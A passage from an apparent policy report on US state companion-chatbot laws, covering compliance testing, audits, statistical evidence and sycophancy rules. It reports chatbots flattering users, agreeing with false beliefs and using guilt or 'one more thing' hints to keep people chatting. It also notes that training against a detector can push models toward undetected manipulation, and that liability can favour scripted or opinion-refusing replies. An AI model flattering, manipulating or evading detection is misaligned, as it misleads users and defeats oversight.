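A developer could also use a detector's score as a penalty in reinforcement learning, so the model learns to avoid whatever the detector flags. Users benefit if the model stops writing "please don't leave me".

The CompanionGuard detector caught about 74 percent of harmful replies in its test. If training removed all of those and no others, the detector would find no harmful replies, even though about 26 percent of the original ones remained.

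Training could also increase that remainder by pushing the model toward manipulation that the detector doesn't recognize. A companion might replace its pleas with hints that it has one more thing to say. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, such hints kept people in the chat far longer. A developer that trains against one detector should therefore measure the result with another, or with human graders who look for the effect on the user instead of a list of phrases.

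### Where to put the rule

Implementing a rule in the interface changes the model's general character least. A timer or banner that stays out of the model's input doesn't change its replies. A separate detector also leaves the weights unchanged, and it affects only the conversations it flags. But if it replaces a bad reply with a canned one, the canned reply becomes part of the conversation, and the model may imitate its tone in later turns.

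A system prompt is easy to remove but can have wide effects while in use. Ibrahim and colleagues found that prompting models to be warm did less harm, and less consistent harm, than training them to be warm. In the worst cases, when users stated false beliefs, accuracy still fell by 14 points for Qwen-32B and 12 for Llama-70B. Shi and colleagues found that a warm prompt lowered Llama-3.1-8B's medical reasoning score from 43 to 22 percent but raised its mathematics score from 39 to 65 percent, changes that would be hard to predict from reading the prompt. A more selective prompt, which asked GPT-4o-mini for warmth on emotional matters and directness on facts, kept the model's mathematics score within about one point of the original.

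Post-training is the most disruptive option because it changes the model everywhere, including for operators in states without such a law. Timers, break reminders and AI notices belong in the interface, and a detector can trigger the crisis banner. Retraining is worth the risk for guilt, secrecy and flattery, because they depend on the meaning of a whole conversation and neither a banner nor a short instruction is likely to control them for long.

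A developer that retrains a model to follow a conduct rule can isolate the rule's effects by training a second copy on the same conversations with the replies unchanged. It would then compare the two copies on medical accuracy, honesty, sycophancy and responses to distress. Comparing the retrained model only with the original would mix the rule's effects with the damage that further training ordinarily causes.

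## Statistical and audit evidence that a chatbot complies

An operator that has retrained its model or added a filter still has to show that the chatbot now follows the law. Ordinary software testing is enough for a timer or a banner, since a test can confirm whether the reminder appears at three hours. Rules proposed by the Colorado Attorney General in August 2026 would make the AI notice for minors just as easy to check, because it would have to stay on screen throughout the chat, in type at least as large as any other text on the interface.

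The model's replies are much harder to check. A language model gives a probability to each possible next word fragment, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can get a safe reply on one try and an unsafe reply on the next. If a prompt gets an unsafe reply once in a hundred tries on average, ten tries have less than a 10 percent chance of producing one. No test can cover every conversation either, since ten possible messages at each of ten turns make ten billion conversations. Operators also change their products so often that a test result can be out of date before anyone writes it up.

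### Whether one bad reply is a violation

How much an operator has to prove depends on what the statute treats as a violation.

| What the law requires | Where | Does one bad reply breach it? | Money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crisis protocol | SB 243 | No | At least $1,000 per violation for an injured person |
| Reasonable measures | Adam's Law | No | Up to $5,000 per affected child if negligent, $15,000 if intentional |
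| Reasonable or technically feasible measures | Colorado | No, but the operator may have to explain it | Up to $20,000 per violation |
| Measures that meet industry standards | Connecticut | No | Set by the state's unfair trade practices law |
| No unsafe feature "at any point" | New York | Arguably yes | Up to $25,000 per violation |

SB 243 regulates the operator's protocol rather than each reply. Under Adam's Law, as published by CalMatters, penalties depend on fault. A harmed child can also sue for damages, but emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious distress. One flattering reply that got past sensible safeguards would not normally violate either law.

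Colorado requires operators to take "technically feasible" measures against sexual content for minors and "reasonable" measures against simulated emotional dependence. Healthier Colorado (2026), an advocacy group that supported the law, interprets "technically feasible" as anything the technology can do, regardless of cost. On that reading, an operator whose chatbot sends a minor sexual content would have to explain why no available safeguard could have stopped it. The group also notes that the law does not cap an operator's total liability.

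Connecticut nearly adopted a standard that no chatbot could meet. An earlier version of the bill barred operators from giving minors a companion "capable of" certain acts, such as encouraging self-harm, according to an official analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). Testing could not have shown compliance, because a single bad reply would have proved the capability, and almost any language model will produce almost any text for a persistent enough user. In early May, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) warned that the law might work as a ban on chatbots for people under 18, which fits the "capable of" wording better than the enacted wording.

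The final text of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) requires measures that "meet or exceed industry standards" but doesn't identify those standards. If the phrase means common practice, an operator could defend itself by showing that its chatbot is no worse than its competitors'. But Liao and colleagues found that harmful replies were common in several of the products they tested, so an operator could match its competitors and still do a lot of harm.

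New York's wording is the strictest. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the text of S9051B, defines unsafe features as design features that produce any listed output "at any point" in an interaction. The attorney general could argue that one flattering reply proves the feature exists. The operator could answer that a rare error is not a design feature, but the words "at any point" favor the attorney general. The law also doesn't specify whether violations are counted by reply, conversation, user or feature, which could change a fine a thousandfold.

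The New York law defines a covered minor as someone the operator actually knows is a minor. This knowledge requirement does little to protect operators, because the ban also covers anyone who hasn't passed an age check.

### How much a clean test result proves

If a chatbot's true failure rate is p, the chance that an operator finds no failures in n independent test conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. An operator that finds no failures in 30,000 tests can therefore be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 in 10,000 conversations fail.

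Suppose that New Yorkers who are minors, or whose age the operator hasn't established, have ten million conversations with the chatbot. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, these could include 1,000 failures. If the attorney general found them all and a court imposed the maximum penalty for each, the operator would owe $25 million. This is an upper bound, since the true failure rate could be far lower.

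Lowering the ceiling to one failure would take 30 million tests with no failures. At an assumed five cents per simulated conversation, the tests would cost $1.5 million, which is small compared with the possible fine. A large operator can probably afford that, but the tests would establish this ceiling only if they resemble real conversations and a reliable judge grades them.

Tests more often find a few failures than none. Three failures in 30,000 tests put the ceiling on the failure rate at about 1 in 3,900, or 2,600 failures in ten million conversations. If an operator fixes those three failures and reruns the same tests, it will probably get a clean result, but that shows only that it fixed those three. To estimate the new failure rate, it needs new tests that weren't used to make the repairs.

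An overall failure rate can also hide a serious problem. If 0.15 percent of conversations involve a suicidal crisis, and 1 in 10,000 of all conversations contains a harmful crisis reply, then about one crisis conversation in 15 contains such a reply. Around 45 crisis tests with no harmful replies would be enough to support the 1 in 10,000 figure. Operators should therefore report failures as a share of the conversations in which the failure could happen. For flattery, that share must cover all conversations, because flattery can occur in any of them.

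### Why real tests prove less

The calculation assumes that each test is drawn independently from real conversations and is graded correctly. Real tests don't fully meet either assumption. The table uses invented but plausible figures to show how many failures ten million conversations could contain after 30,000 tests without a failure.

| Weakness in the test | Possible failures |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000 |
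| The judge model misses one failure in five | 1,250 |
| The scripts leave out 1 percent of real conversations, and 5 percent of those fail | about 6,000 |
| The tests are 100 rewordings each of 300 scenarios | about 11,000 |

The last row has the largest effect because rewordings of one scenario tend to succeed or fail together. A standard correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of rewordings per scenario and ρ is the correlation between their results. With a correlation of only 0.1, 30,000 tests provide about as much information as 2,750 independent ones. An operator therefore learns more from adding new scenarios than from rewording existing ones again.

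Judge errors look minor in the table because it assumes they are spread evenly over all failures. More tests can make up for a judge that misses one failure in five at random, which is about the rate Bentley and colleagues found. But no number of tests will reveal a kind of failure that the judge never recognizes, such as a chatbot hinting that it has one more thing to say.

The scripts have a similar problem. A set of 20-turn chats doesn't measure the risk per reply at turn 200, which may be higher, and it doesn't cover slang that teenagers adopted last month.

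Any result also applies only to the version tested. If an update doubled the failure rate from 1 to 2 in 10,000, an operator would need roughly 180,000 tests of each version for an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. Most developers run far fewer, so they could easily miss an increase this small, though they would catch a drastic one.

### Risk assessments and audits in California

Adam's Law sets no maximum failure rate. From July 1, 2027, an operator must instead carry out a risk assessment before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot. A modification is substantial if it materially changes how the chatbot works or performs, which would cover most new models and possibly a major change to a system prompt. The assessment has to contain:

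- a summary of the results for each kind of harm the law covers, including foreseeable physical harm and severe psychological harm
- citations to the public benchmarks and research that the operator consulted
- a description of any tests that don't rely on public benchmarks, or a reason for not running any
- the child safety experts whom the operator consulted in developing new tests

The operator must then take and document measures that reasonably mitigate the risks. It could cite *DistressBench* or *K-Bench* for crisis replies, but it would probably have to write its own tests for conduct such as discouraging a child from taking breaks. The requirement that an operator give a reason for using only public benchmarks is sensible, because developers can train on a published test, deliberately or by accident, and a high score may then reflect memorized answers.

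The first independent audits are due by January 1, 2029, with further audits every two years. An operator also needs an audit before it releases a modification that it has assessed as riskier for children. The auditor gets access to the documentation, though the operator may require that the review take place at its own offices and may restrict note-taking.

The auditor's report must describe the operator's policies, its internal controls, its departures from the law and the testing behind its safeguards. The law does not expressly require the auditor to test the chatbot, so an audit could confirm that the operator followed its procedures without measuring how often the chatbot tells a child to keep a secret.

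The audits will also leave out operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue, which are exempt until 2032. That probably includes the makers of most companion apps, including some that did worst in the tests by Liao and colleagues. The public will see only a high-level summary. The attorney general receives a fuller one and can demand the report itself for cause, but must keep it confidential.

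The statute contains two versions of the audit section, and which one applies depends on whether another bill, AB 1405, takes effect by January 1, 2027. Only one version sets its own rules on auditors' independence and requires the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury.

Under Adam's Law, operators must check by January 2028 that representative groups of children and parents can find and use the safety features. The law doesn't require representative samples for any other test, including tests of what the chatbot writes.

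### Colorado's list of evidence

Colorado's proposed rules are more useful to an engineer because they list what the state will consider. For sexual content, where the standard is technical feasibility, the factors include:

- whether other companies already use comparable safeguards
- whether commercially available technology could substantially reduce the risk
- whether the operator tested its safeguards with realistic scenarios involving minors, and again after model updates
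- whether it monitored the chatbot and acted on users' reports
- whether it has records of the alternatives it considered and why they weren't feasible

Another factor is whether an alternative could reduce the risk, including redesigning the service or "choosing not to deploy" it. An operator can always choose not to deploy, so if the state gave this factor much weight, a duty to take feasible measures would be close to an output prohibition. But it is one of several factors, and the state will probably rely on it only for products with no working safeguards.

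For emotional dependence, the draft lists six behaviors to test. The chatbot should not suggest that it is human, claim a romantic relationship between a minor and an adult, draw a child away from trusted adults, encourage secrecy, present itself as the child's main relationship or the only one who understands them, or use loneliness or guilt to keep the child talking. A developer could turn each of these almost directly into a set of test conversations. New York's list of banned features is similar, but operators get no credit under it for having tested.

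Under the draft, the state would also consider whether a chatbot's training "failed to address" sycophantic behavior when deciding whether the chatbot is designed to simulate companionship. That decision affects some of the exemptions. A small operator that rents its model would have to get the information about training from the developer.

The draft requires methods for determining age to have measured accuracy in line with industry rates. Operators would report how many users they first took for adults and later found to be minors, and the reverse. These counts would leave out every teenager whom the operator never identified as a minor. OpenAI has published no such error rates for ChatGPT's age prediction.

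Colorado circulated a revised draft on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26, so the final factors may differ. The chatbot law doesn't require rules, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. But the state must adopt the rules on automated decisions in the same package before January 1, 2027, and the chatbot rules will probably become final with them.

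### What referral counts can reveal

From July 2027, operators in California must report how many crisis referrals they issued in the past year. A higher number could mean that the detector catches more people at risk, that it raises more false alarms, or that the chatbot has more users or more users in distress. A lower number is just as ambiguous, because the operator may have raised its alarm threshold or users may have learned to avoid the words that bring up the hotline panel.

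Colorado's draft would fix part of this by also requiring operators to report their total number of conversations and the share of referrals that went to people who had expressed suicidal thoughts or a risk of self-harm. In the earlier example of a million users, 1,500 of them at risk, one detector issues about 11,300 referrals, of which 12 percent are justified. The other issues about 2,350, of which 57 percent are justified. In California, the first operator would seem to have helped nearly five times as many people. With Colorado's figures, anyone could multiply the number of referrals by the justified share and find that both operators reached about 1,350 at-risk users.

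Neither state's count includes the 150 people whom both detectors missed. Colorado would have operators describe how they find missed cases and report values for reliability measures they choose themselves, which will make comparison difficult. The best remedy would be to require every operator to have clinicians check a random sample of conversations that triggered no alarm, as the Ash audit did.

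The August draft also contains a mistake about dates. The first report is due by July 1, 2027, but is supposed to cover all of 2027.

### Logs, regression tests and privacy

To answer a regulator's questions, an operator needs records of what its product did. For each conversation, it can log the model and system prompt versions, the detector's scores, the user's age bracket, and when the software showed notices and referrals. These records can prove that a timer ran or a hotline panel appeared without including the user's messages. They are still sensitive, because a self-harm score of 0.92 next to an account number is effectively health information.

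An auditor can tell whether a reply was flattering or encouraged secrecy only by reading the text. Keeping every transcript would be the easiest way to preserve that evidence, but also the worst for privacy. People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, and hackers, litigants or a parent who is causing the user's problems can obtain stored transcripts. Some users may stop confiding in the chatbot if they know the company keeps everything.

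The strength of the evidence depends on the number of conversations the operator checks, not the share. If a random sample of 30,000 real conversations contains no failures, it supports the same 1 in 10,000 ceiling on the failure rate as 30,000 simulations with no failures, and it avoids the problem of unrealistic scripts. That sample would be 0.3 percent of ten million conversations. The operator could strip out names, delete the sample after review and keep no other text except what the law requires, such as the records of serious self-harm risk that Adam's Law makes it preserve for three years. If each conversation took two minutes to read, the review would take 1,000 hours, which a large company could afford. A small company could have a judge model read the sample first and have people check its verdicts.

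Regression tests are a fixed set of conversations that developers rerun after every change to check whether it broke something that used to work. Each conversation needs several runs because replies vary. The set should include every serious failure that users have reported. It should also cover users' refusals of help as well as their first disclosures, since the newer chatbots in the September study stopped making referrals sooner than the older ones did. Developers should keep some tests hidden from anyone who trains the model.

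Incident reports can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. Adam's Law requires operators to let outsiders report child safety incidents, and California's attorney general must open a public channel for complaints by January 2028. New York's attorney general must also maintain a complaints website. But these reports can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because people report what upsets them, and a teenager who enjoys being flattered or has agreed to keep a secret will not complain.

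Good records can also be a legal risk. An operator that tests carefully will find failures, and a prosecutor may later use its records to show that it knew about them. Under Adam's Law, that evidence could help turn a $5,000 negligent violation into a $15,000 intentional one. Colorado's draft counters the incentive to avoid careful testing by treating documented tests and prompt repairs as evidence of compliance, an approach states should follow if they want honest testing.

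### The dispute over standards

Business groups want to know in advance what will satisfy the state. *Comment on Colorado ADMT* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, asks Colorado for objective indicators that separate permitted companionship, role-play and emotional support from prohibited dependence. The Chamber also fears that the rule on ignoring signs of a user's age could impose strict liability, meaning liability without fault, on companies acting in good faith. It wants lighter reporting for smaller operators and objects to letting the state demand the documents behind any figure within 30 days. NetChoice (2026), a trade association of internet companies, asks for flexible standards and objective safety criteria.

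These last two requests conflict. With an objective test, such as a maximum failure rate on a named benchmark, companies can know whether they comply, but they also have a reason to train for that benchmark. A flexible standard avoids this but leaves an operator unsure whether it complies until a regulator or court has judged its measures. Colorado's factors are a reasonable compromise because they specify what to test without setting a pass mark.

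The 30-day deadline could burden a small firm, but if the state had no power to check annual reports, it would have to rely on each company's own account.

Wilson (2026), in *Parent Advocates Seeking AI Chatbot Protections in Colorado*, reports that parents of children harmed by chatbots and social media consider the terms "technically feasible" and "reasonable" in Colorado's law too weak because the words leave too much to the technology companies. Members of the parents' group Blue Rising want the legislature to strengthen the law next year. The privacy group EPIC (2026), with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay, asked the state to use its rules to close loopholes in the statute.

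A duty of care would go further than either kind of measures standard by making the operator responsible for avoiding unreasonable risks in general, including ones that no list of banned conduct mentions. An earlier version of Adam's Law would have imposed such a duty, requiring operators to ensure that a companion chatbot did not pose an unreasonable risk of covered harm to a minor. It would also have allowed a harmed child to seek punitive damages. The final law dropped both provisions.

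The argument for a general duty of care is strong where the lists have gaps. Narrow bans on acting lonely, for example, miss the most effective appeal that De Freitas and colleagues tested, a hint that the chatbot has one more thing to say. A duty of care would also make failure rates matter, because a court would have to ask how likely a harm was and what it would have cost to prevent. But nobody would know which rates were acceptable until courts had decided several cases, and a cautious small operator might exclude teenagers. A general duty combined with a list of tests like Colorado's would give developers more guidance than either alone.

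### Enforcement so far

Most of these laws are too new to enforce, since all but three of the states Tobey and colleagues counted start theirs in 2027. The eight state attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October mainly allege that the company made unfounded claims about safety, rather than that it breached a crisis protocol or a ban on flattery.

According to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), Colorado's October draft kept the January 1 start date, but the accompanying letter said that the attorney general would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. The Chamber replied that this statement was not binding. It asked for at least twelve months after the final rules, or for a chance to fix violations before any penalty, with isolated errors treated separately from systemic ones. Law360's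 *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that businesses made similar complaints about the short deadline at the October hearing.

The Chamber's concern about the promise is reasonable. Phil Weiser, the attorney general who made it, ran for governor in November and leaves his post in January, so his successor will decide what counts as egregious. Writing the policy into the rules would protect companies that make honest mistakes, and it would add little risk for children if the exemption excluded failures the company already knew about.

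The suits against OpenAI also give operators a reason to measure failures properly before the newer laws take effect. A company that advertises its chatbot as 95 percent reliable may have to show how many conversations it tested, who graded them and what it counted as a failure, even in a state without a conduct statute.

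## Whether the mandates support honesty and reduce sycophancy

The clauses in Adam's Law and S9051B that most affect a chatbot's honesty concern flattery, opinions, memory, emotional support and claims to have feelings. None of them requires the chatbot's answers to be true, so an operator could comply with all of them and still mislead its users.

### How California's sycophancy rule became a flattery rule

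The June 25 draft of SB 1119 defined a reply as "sycophantic" if it validated a user's preferences or desires "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026). The draft required operators to prevent "excessively sycophantic" replies, meaning those likely to subvert or impair the user's autonomy, decision-making or choice. That test comes almost word for word from California's definition of a dark pattern, an interface that manipulates people. Attorneys general from 42 states had already compared sycophantic replies to dark patterns in a letter to AI developers.

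An engineer could hardly apply this definition to a single reply. Suppose a chatbot tells a 14-year-old that her short story is wonderful. Whether that reply optimizes engagement depends on the operator's purpose, or on how praise affects later use. The operator could measure that effect by randomly varying how much praise children get and counting how often they return, but it would then be giving some children more of what the bill was meant to limit.

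The final text, which CalMatters reproduces, drops both definitions. It requires reasonable measures against "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context", a standard human labelers can apply to a conversation. Calling a story "wonderful" is disproportionate if the plot is muddled but fair if the story is very good, so a tutor can still praise good work.

New York's rule became broader as the bill progressed. The January draft, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), barred outputs that put flattery or sycophancy ahead of the user's safety. The enacted version, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), bars flattery and sycophancy whether or not they affect safety. In *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too*, Popular AI (2026) asks whether "That's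 a smart question" would break this rule, and the law's text doesn't make this clear.

The Business Council of New York State objected in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier version of the bill imposed strict liability on conduct that isn't deceptive. That is a fair criticism of the flattery clause, because telling a student that her proof is elegant isn't deceptive if it's true.

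### Agreement with false beliefs

Suppose a 16-year-old with the flu tells a chatbot that his leftover antibiotics should clear it up by the weekend. The chatbot answers, "Yes, take them with food." It doesn't praise him, but it agrees with a false belief that could harm him. The table compares this reply with three others.

| Reply to a minor | California's flattery clause | New York's clause |
|---|---|---|
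| "This is the best essay I've ever read", about an average essay | Covers it | Covers it |
| "Yes, take them with food", about antibiotics for flu | Misses it | Depends on what "sycophancy" means |
| "She was wrong and you owe her nothing", after one side of a quarrel | Misses it | Depends on what "sycophancy" means |
| "The proof is correct and the last step is elegant", when it is | Allows it | May ban it |

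Dictionaries define sycophancy as servile flattery, while AI researchers also use the word for agreement with a user's mistakes. If a court used the dictionary definition, New York's clause would not cover the antibiotics reply either. The researchers' broader meaning would make New York's the better rule for honesty, because the clause would then cover the errors most likely to hurt someone. The attorney general, who can issue rules under the law, could settle which meaning applies.

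The risk assessment under California's Adam's Law is a partial remedy. It covers foreseeable physical harm, which should include harm from bad medical advice but wouldn't normally include a false belief about a friend or a historical event.

Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy* describes a study in which models often gave in when users told them they were wrong. When users argued in advance against disagreement they expected, the sycophancy rate was 61.75 percent. The study included medical questions, where giving in can be dangerous. Newer models may do better.

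A developer can measure sycophancy without judging tone. It asks the model a set of questions, asks them again with the user stating a false belief, and subtracts the first error rate from the second. If the model gets 10 percent wrong without the false belief and 30 percent wrong with it, the belief accounts for 20 percentage points. Neither law requires this test, though an operator could include it in a California risk assessment.

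OpenAI's Model Spec contained much the same standard in 2025. It said that the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question, and that models should give criticism when users ask for it. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, prohibits Claude from flattering users or telling even white lies. Unlike California's clause, both documents therefore cover false agreement as well as praise.

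In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, and one of the other four is honesty and transparency. Anthropic treats honesty as close to an absolute limit on what Claude may assert. The difference could matter when someone writes, "Just tell me I'm right." OpenAI's models have to weigh faithfulness to that request against honesty, while Claude has less room to comply. Neither company's document is evidence of how often its models follow it.

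### The study that legislators cited

The committee's analysis of the June draft relied on a Stanford study led by Myra Cheng, with the linguist Dan Jurafsky as senior author. In the study, chatbots validated users' behavior, including deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior, an average of 49 percent more often than crowdsourced human answers did. This figure is relative, so if people had approved of 40 of every 100 actions, the chatbots would have approved of about 60. The models came from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to the Associated Press (2026).

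The team also found that a single interaction with a sycophantic AI left participants more convinced they were right and less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict. Participants trusted such chatbots more and wanted to use them again.

Strangers who answer questions online may be blunter than friends, so part of the 49 percent gap could reflect harsh people rather than indulgent chatbots. The experiments avoid this problem because they compared how different chatbots affected participants. But they measured what people said after a short chat, not whether any friendship ended. The Week's *AI sycophancy* reports Cheng's concern that users may lose the skills to handle difficult social situations, which would take years to test.

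The Daily Signal's *Research Sheds Light on the Promise and Peril of AI* adds that the participants were not school-age children, but both flattery clauses are written for minors. Teenagers may be easier to influence than adults, but this study can't confirm that.

The bigger problem is that California's final clause no longer matches the evidence. The study measured chatbots taking the user's side, and the June draft at least mentioned validating users, but the final law mentions only praise and flattery. A chatbot that calmly tells a boy he was right to humiliate his brother would do the harm the committee described without breaching the flattery clause.

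### Opinions

S9051B bars outputs framed as the chatbot's "personal opinions or emotional appeals", and the final text adds that this applies whether they are "prompted or unprompted". The chatbot therefore can't lawfully give a minor a personal opinion, even if the minor asks for one.

The clause restricts how a chatbot frames disagreement but still lets it disagree. Suppose a 17-year-old asks what the chatbot thinks of his plan to leave school and live on income from streaming video games. The reply "I think that's a mistake" is framed as an opinion. "Most streamers earn very little, and your plan has no income for the first year" gives him the same warning and probably breaks no rule. It's also the better answer, because he can check it.

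Some useful judgments are harder to restate as facts. If a girl asks whether her apology to a friend sounds sincere, a chatbot can answer "I think the second sentence sounds defensive," which presents the judgment as one fallible reading. "The second sentence is defensive" complies with the rule more clearly but sounds more certain than it should. The rule can thus make a model less honest by pushing it toward overconfidence.

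The clause does prevent some manipulation. A companion that says "I don't think your mother respects you" can damage a family without pleading or asking for secrecy, so the clauses on emotional appeals and isolation might not cover it. A narrower ban on opinions that disparage the people close to a child, or that appeal to the child's relationship with the chatbot, would prohibit this remark and still allow the advice about the apology.

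Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should give its honest assessment even when it is unwelcome, though it may keep its views on contested political questions to itself. New York's clause conflicts with this guidance for minors and for every adult who hasn't passed an age check.

The worst response to the mandates would be to train the model to answer every request for judgment with "As an AI, I don't have opinions." A developer can check for this by giving the chatbot 200 plans that each have a serious flaw, both before and after applying the rule, and measuring the share of replies that point out the flaw. If the share falls, the model has become less candid.

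The rules should take age into account. CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, argued that a 16-year-old researching a school project uses the internet very differently from a 7-year-old, and asked New York to protect only children under 13. That limit would be too low for the rules on self-harm, since Adam Raine was 16. It makes more sense for rules on opinions, because older teenagers need practice weighing views they may reject.

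The January draft of New York's law barred chatbots from using "I", "my" and "me" to describe themselves. The drafters removed that rule, which would have hurt honesty, so under the final law a model can still say "I may be wrong about this."

### Claims to feel

Neither law lets a chatbot tell a child that it misses her, and an ordinary chatbot can truthfully say that it doesn't. The question "Are you conscious?" is harder. Adam's Law forbids a chatbot to claim that it is "sentient, conscious, capable of emotion, or human". It doesn't require the chatbot to deny being conscious, so a model can answer that scientists and philosophers disagree about whether an AI could be. The committee's summary of the June draft did not include the words "capable of emotion". Without them, a companion chatbot could claim to be heartbroken as long as it didn't claim to be conscious.

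New York comes closer to requiring chatbots to deny being sentient. It bars features that are deceptive to minors about the chatbot's "mechanical and non-sentient nature", which treats the question of sentience as settled. It also defines deception to include outputs with a tendency to mislead "credulous and unthinking minors". A young child might well take "nobody knows for sure" to mean yes, so a cautious operator would train its model to say no.

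Training a chatbot to say flatly that it has no subjective experience would go further than OpenAI and Anthropic do. Under OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, models were not to claim confidently that they have or lack subjective experience. Anthropic's constitution treats Claude's moral status as an open question and rejects training Claude to deny it confidently, because the evidence doesn't justify such confidence. A flat "no" may be correct, but a model trained to give it would assert more than its developer claims to know. The habit of overclaiming could also spread to other subjects, as the effects of other narrow training have.

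New York has a good reason for its rule. A child who thinks a chatbot might suffer may feel responsible for it, and several companion apps have exploited that feeling. The chatbot can address this concern without settling whether it can suffer, by telling the child that it is a computer program and that she never has to look after it. For older teenagers, California's approach is more honest because it bars the manipulative claim but lets the chatbot describe the uncertainty accurately.

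### Memory and care

A rule against false intimacy can stop a chatbot from being useful. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an example from the Future of Privacy Forum in which a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a candy bar that contains peanuts. New York's memory clause may bar the chatbot from using the earlier disclosure to warn the child, though California's exemption for safety information would allow the warning.

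An operator could tell every child that the candy bar contains peanuts, without using memory. That works for common allergens but not for a rare drug interaction, which few replies would include for every user. The clause covers information "acquired from the user", so if a parent enters the allergy in the account settings, the operator could argue that the information came from someone else. New York would do better to copy California's exemption than to rely on that argument.

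The Forum's other example is a chatbot that tells a child, "I'm proud of you for telling me that." Brinsa presents it as either encouragement or prohibited flattery. It may also breach New York's bans on suggesting human emotions and on implying a personal relationship. The chatbot could comply with little loss by saying, "That was hard to say, and telling someone can help," which gives the child credit without claiming a pride that the chatbot may not feel.

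The rule on unsolicited questions about emotions is more damaging. Over an hour of homework help, a student might mention that she slept badly, skipped lunch and is avoiding her friends, without describing her mood. Peart and colleagues found that most of the models they tested did badly when signs were scattered like this. A chatbot that noticed the pattern and asked "Have you been feeling low?" could breach the New York law, since she hadn't raised the subject. An operator could have it ask whether she has eaten today, which concerns her health rather than her emotions, but that workaround is a poor substitute for asking how she feels.

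### Whether liability favors a script

Suppose a 15-year-old writes to a chatbot, "I feel like I'm disappearing and you're the only one I can tell." A fixed panel with a hotline number contains no flattery, opinions or claims to have feelings. A lawyer can approve it once, and the software can log every time it appears. A reply written by the model could accidentally violate several clauses of the statutes.

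If one in 10,000 replies composed by the model breached New York's law and drew the maximum penalty of $25,000, the expected cost would be $2.50 per reply, probably far more than the reply earns. That is an upper limit, because the state won't find and fine every breach. But the law has no penalty for a cold or useless reply, so a scripted reply carries less financial risk.

A careful reply can still comply with these laws. Even in New York, the chatbot can probably ask her directly about suicide, since the question responds to her message. California bars the chatbot from encouraging reliance on it for emotional support, but doesn't bar it from giving that support. Anthropic's constitution similarly allows Claude to support someone emotionally while helping them find other people to turn to.

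Relying on a script alone also risks other kinds of liability. The Raines sued OpenAI despite the referrals that the company says ChatGPT gave their son, and Oregon's rule on further intervention starts in January. A large developer that can train and test its model therefore has reasons to offer more than a panel. The developer of a small companion app with a rented model and New York users may decide that offering anything more is too risky.

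In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the think tank ITIF, Ambrose (2026) warns that broad duties of care could cause similar overcorrection, with services making helpful mental health material harder to reach. Ambrose supports crisis referral requirements like SB 243's, so the objection is to vague liability rather than to protecting suicidal users.

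### The commercial reward for flattery

Supporters of these laws argue that companies won't give up flattery voluntarily. Georgetown Law (2025) considered firms unlikely to adopt measures against sycophancy because doing so may conflict with how they make money. The Stanford team warned of "perverse incentives", since the feature that causes harm also keeps people using the product. A company that cuts flattery when its rivals don't may lose users to them. A law that binds every operator removes that disadvantage, at least for the users it covers.

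Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors*, a fact sheet on an earlier draft of the New York bill, says constant validation draws children into attachments that can displace real relationships. It also argues that children who move from homework to personal subjects are more likely to take the replies as advice from a trusted friend. This is a good reason for the mandates to cover general assistants. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigned for the bill, reports that more than 300 New York mental health practitioners endorsed it.

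The evidence of harm to children is less settled than the campaign suggests. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) found little evidence yet of general causal links between design features and emotional harm, but it described growing evidence of a correlation and an emerging consensus among scholars that designing chatbots for engagement is a concern.

A penalty may also lead companies to hide flattery. Suppose flattery earns an operator g dollars per user, the state detects it with probability d, and the fine is F. The operator saves money by stopping if d × F is greater than g, but it could instead keep flattering users and lower d until d × F is less than g. A chatbot could replace "You're brilliant" with "Most people your age would have missed that", which contains no obvious praise and pleases a teenager just as much. It could also praise users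 less and agree with them more, because California's flattery clause doesn't cover agreement. Either change would improve the operator's compliance figures without making its users better informed.

Companies sometimes act without a law. In April 2025, before New York passed the first of these statutes, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it was too flattering. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users. But people had noticed and ridiculed that model's flattery, and they are less likely to complain about a chatbot that agrees with them in less obvious ways.

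Ambrose opposes sycophancy bans altogether, citing a study in *Science* that found users prefer sycophantic models even when the advice is bad. Supporters of regulation cite the same kind of finding to argue that the market rewards harm. The finding shows that people like sycophancy, but the Stanford experiments give reason to doubt that it is good for them. Ambrose also says that Anthropic found only 9 percent of its chatbot's answers to be sycophantic, but at that rate a teenager who gets dozens of answers a day could see several sycophantic ones.

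Ambrose's argument about definitions is stronger. Users may disagree about whether "please" and "thank you" are polite or sycophantic, and ITIF would let parents choose the setting. That is sensible for tone, although many parents never open such controls. It makes no sense for factual agreement, since hardly any parent would choose a chatbot that confirms a child's mistakes about medicine. A better law would let families choose the level of warmth and ordinary praise, and require operators to test whether their models agree with users' false beliefs.

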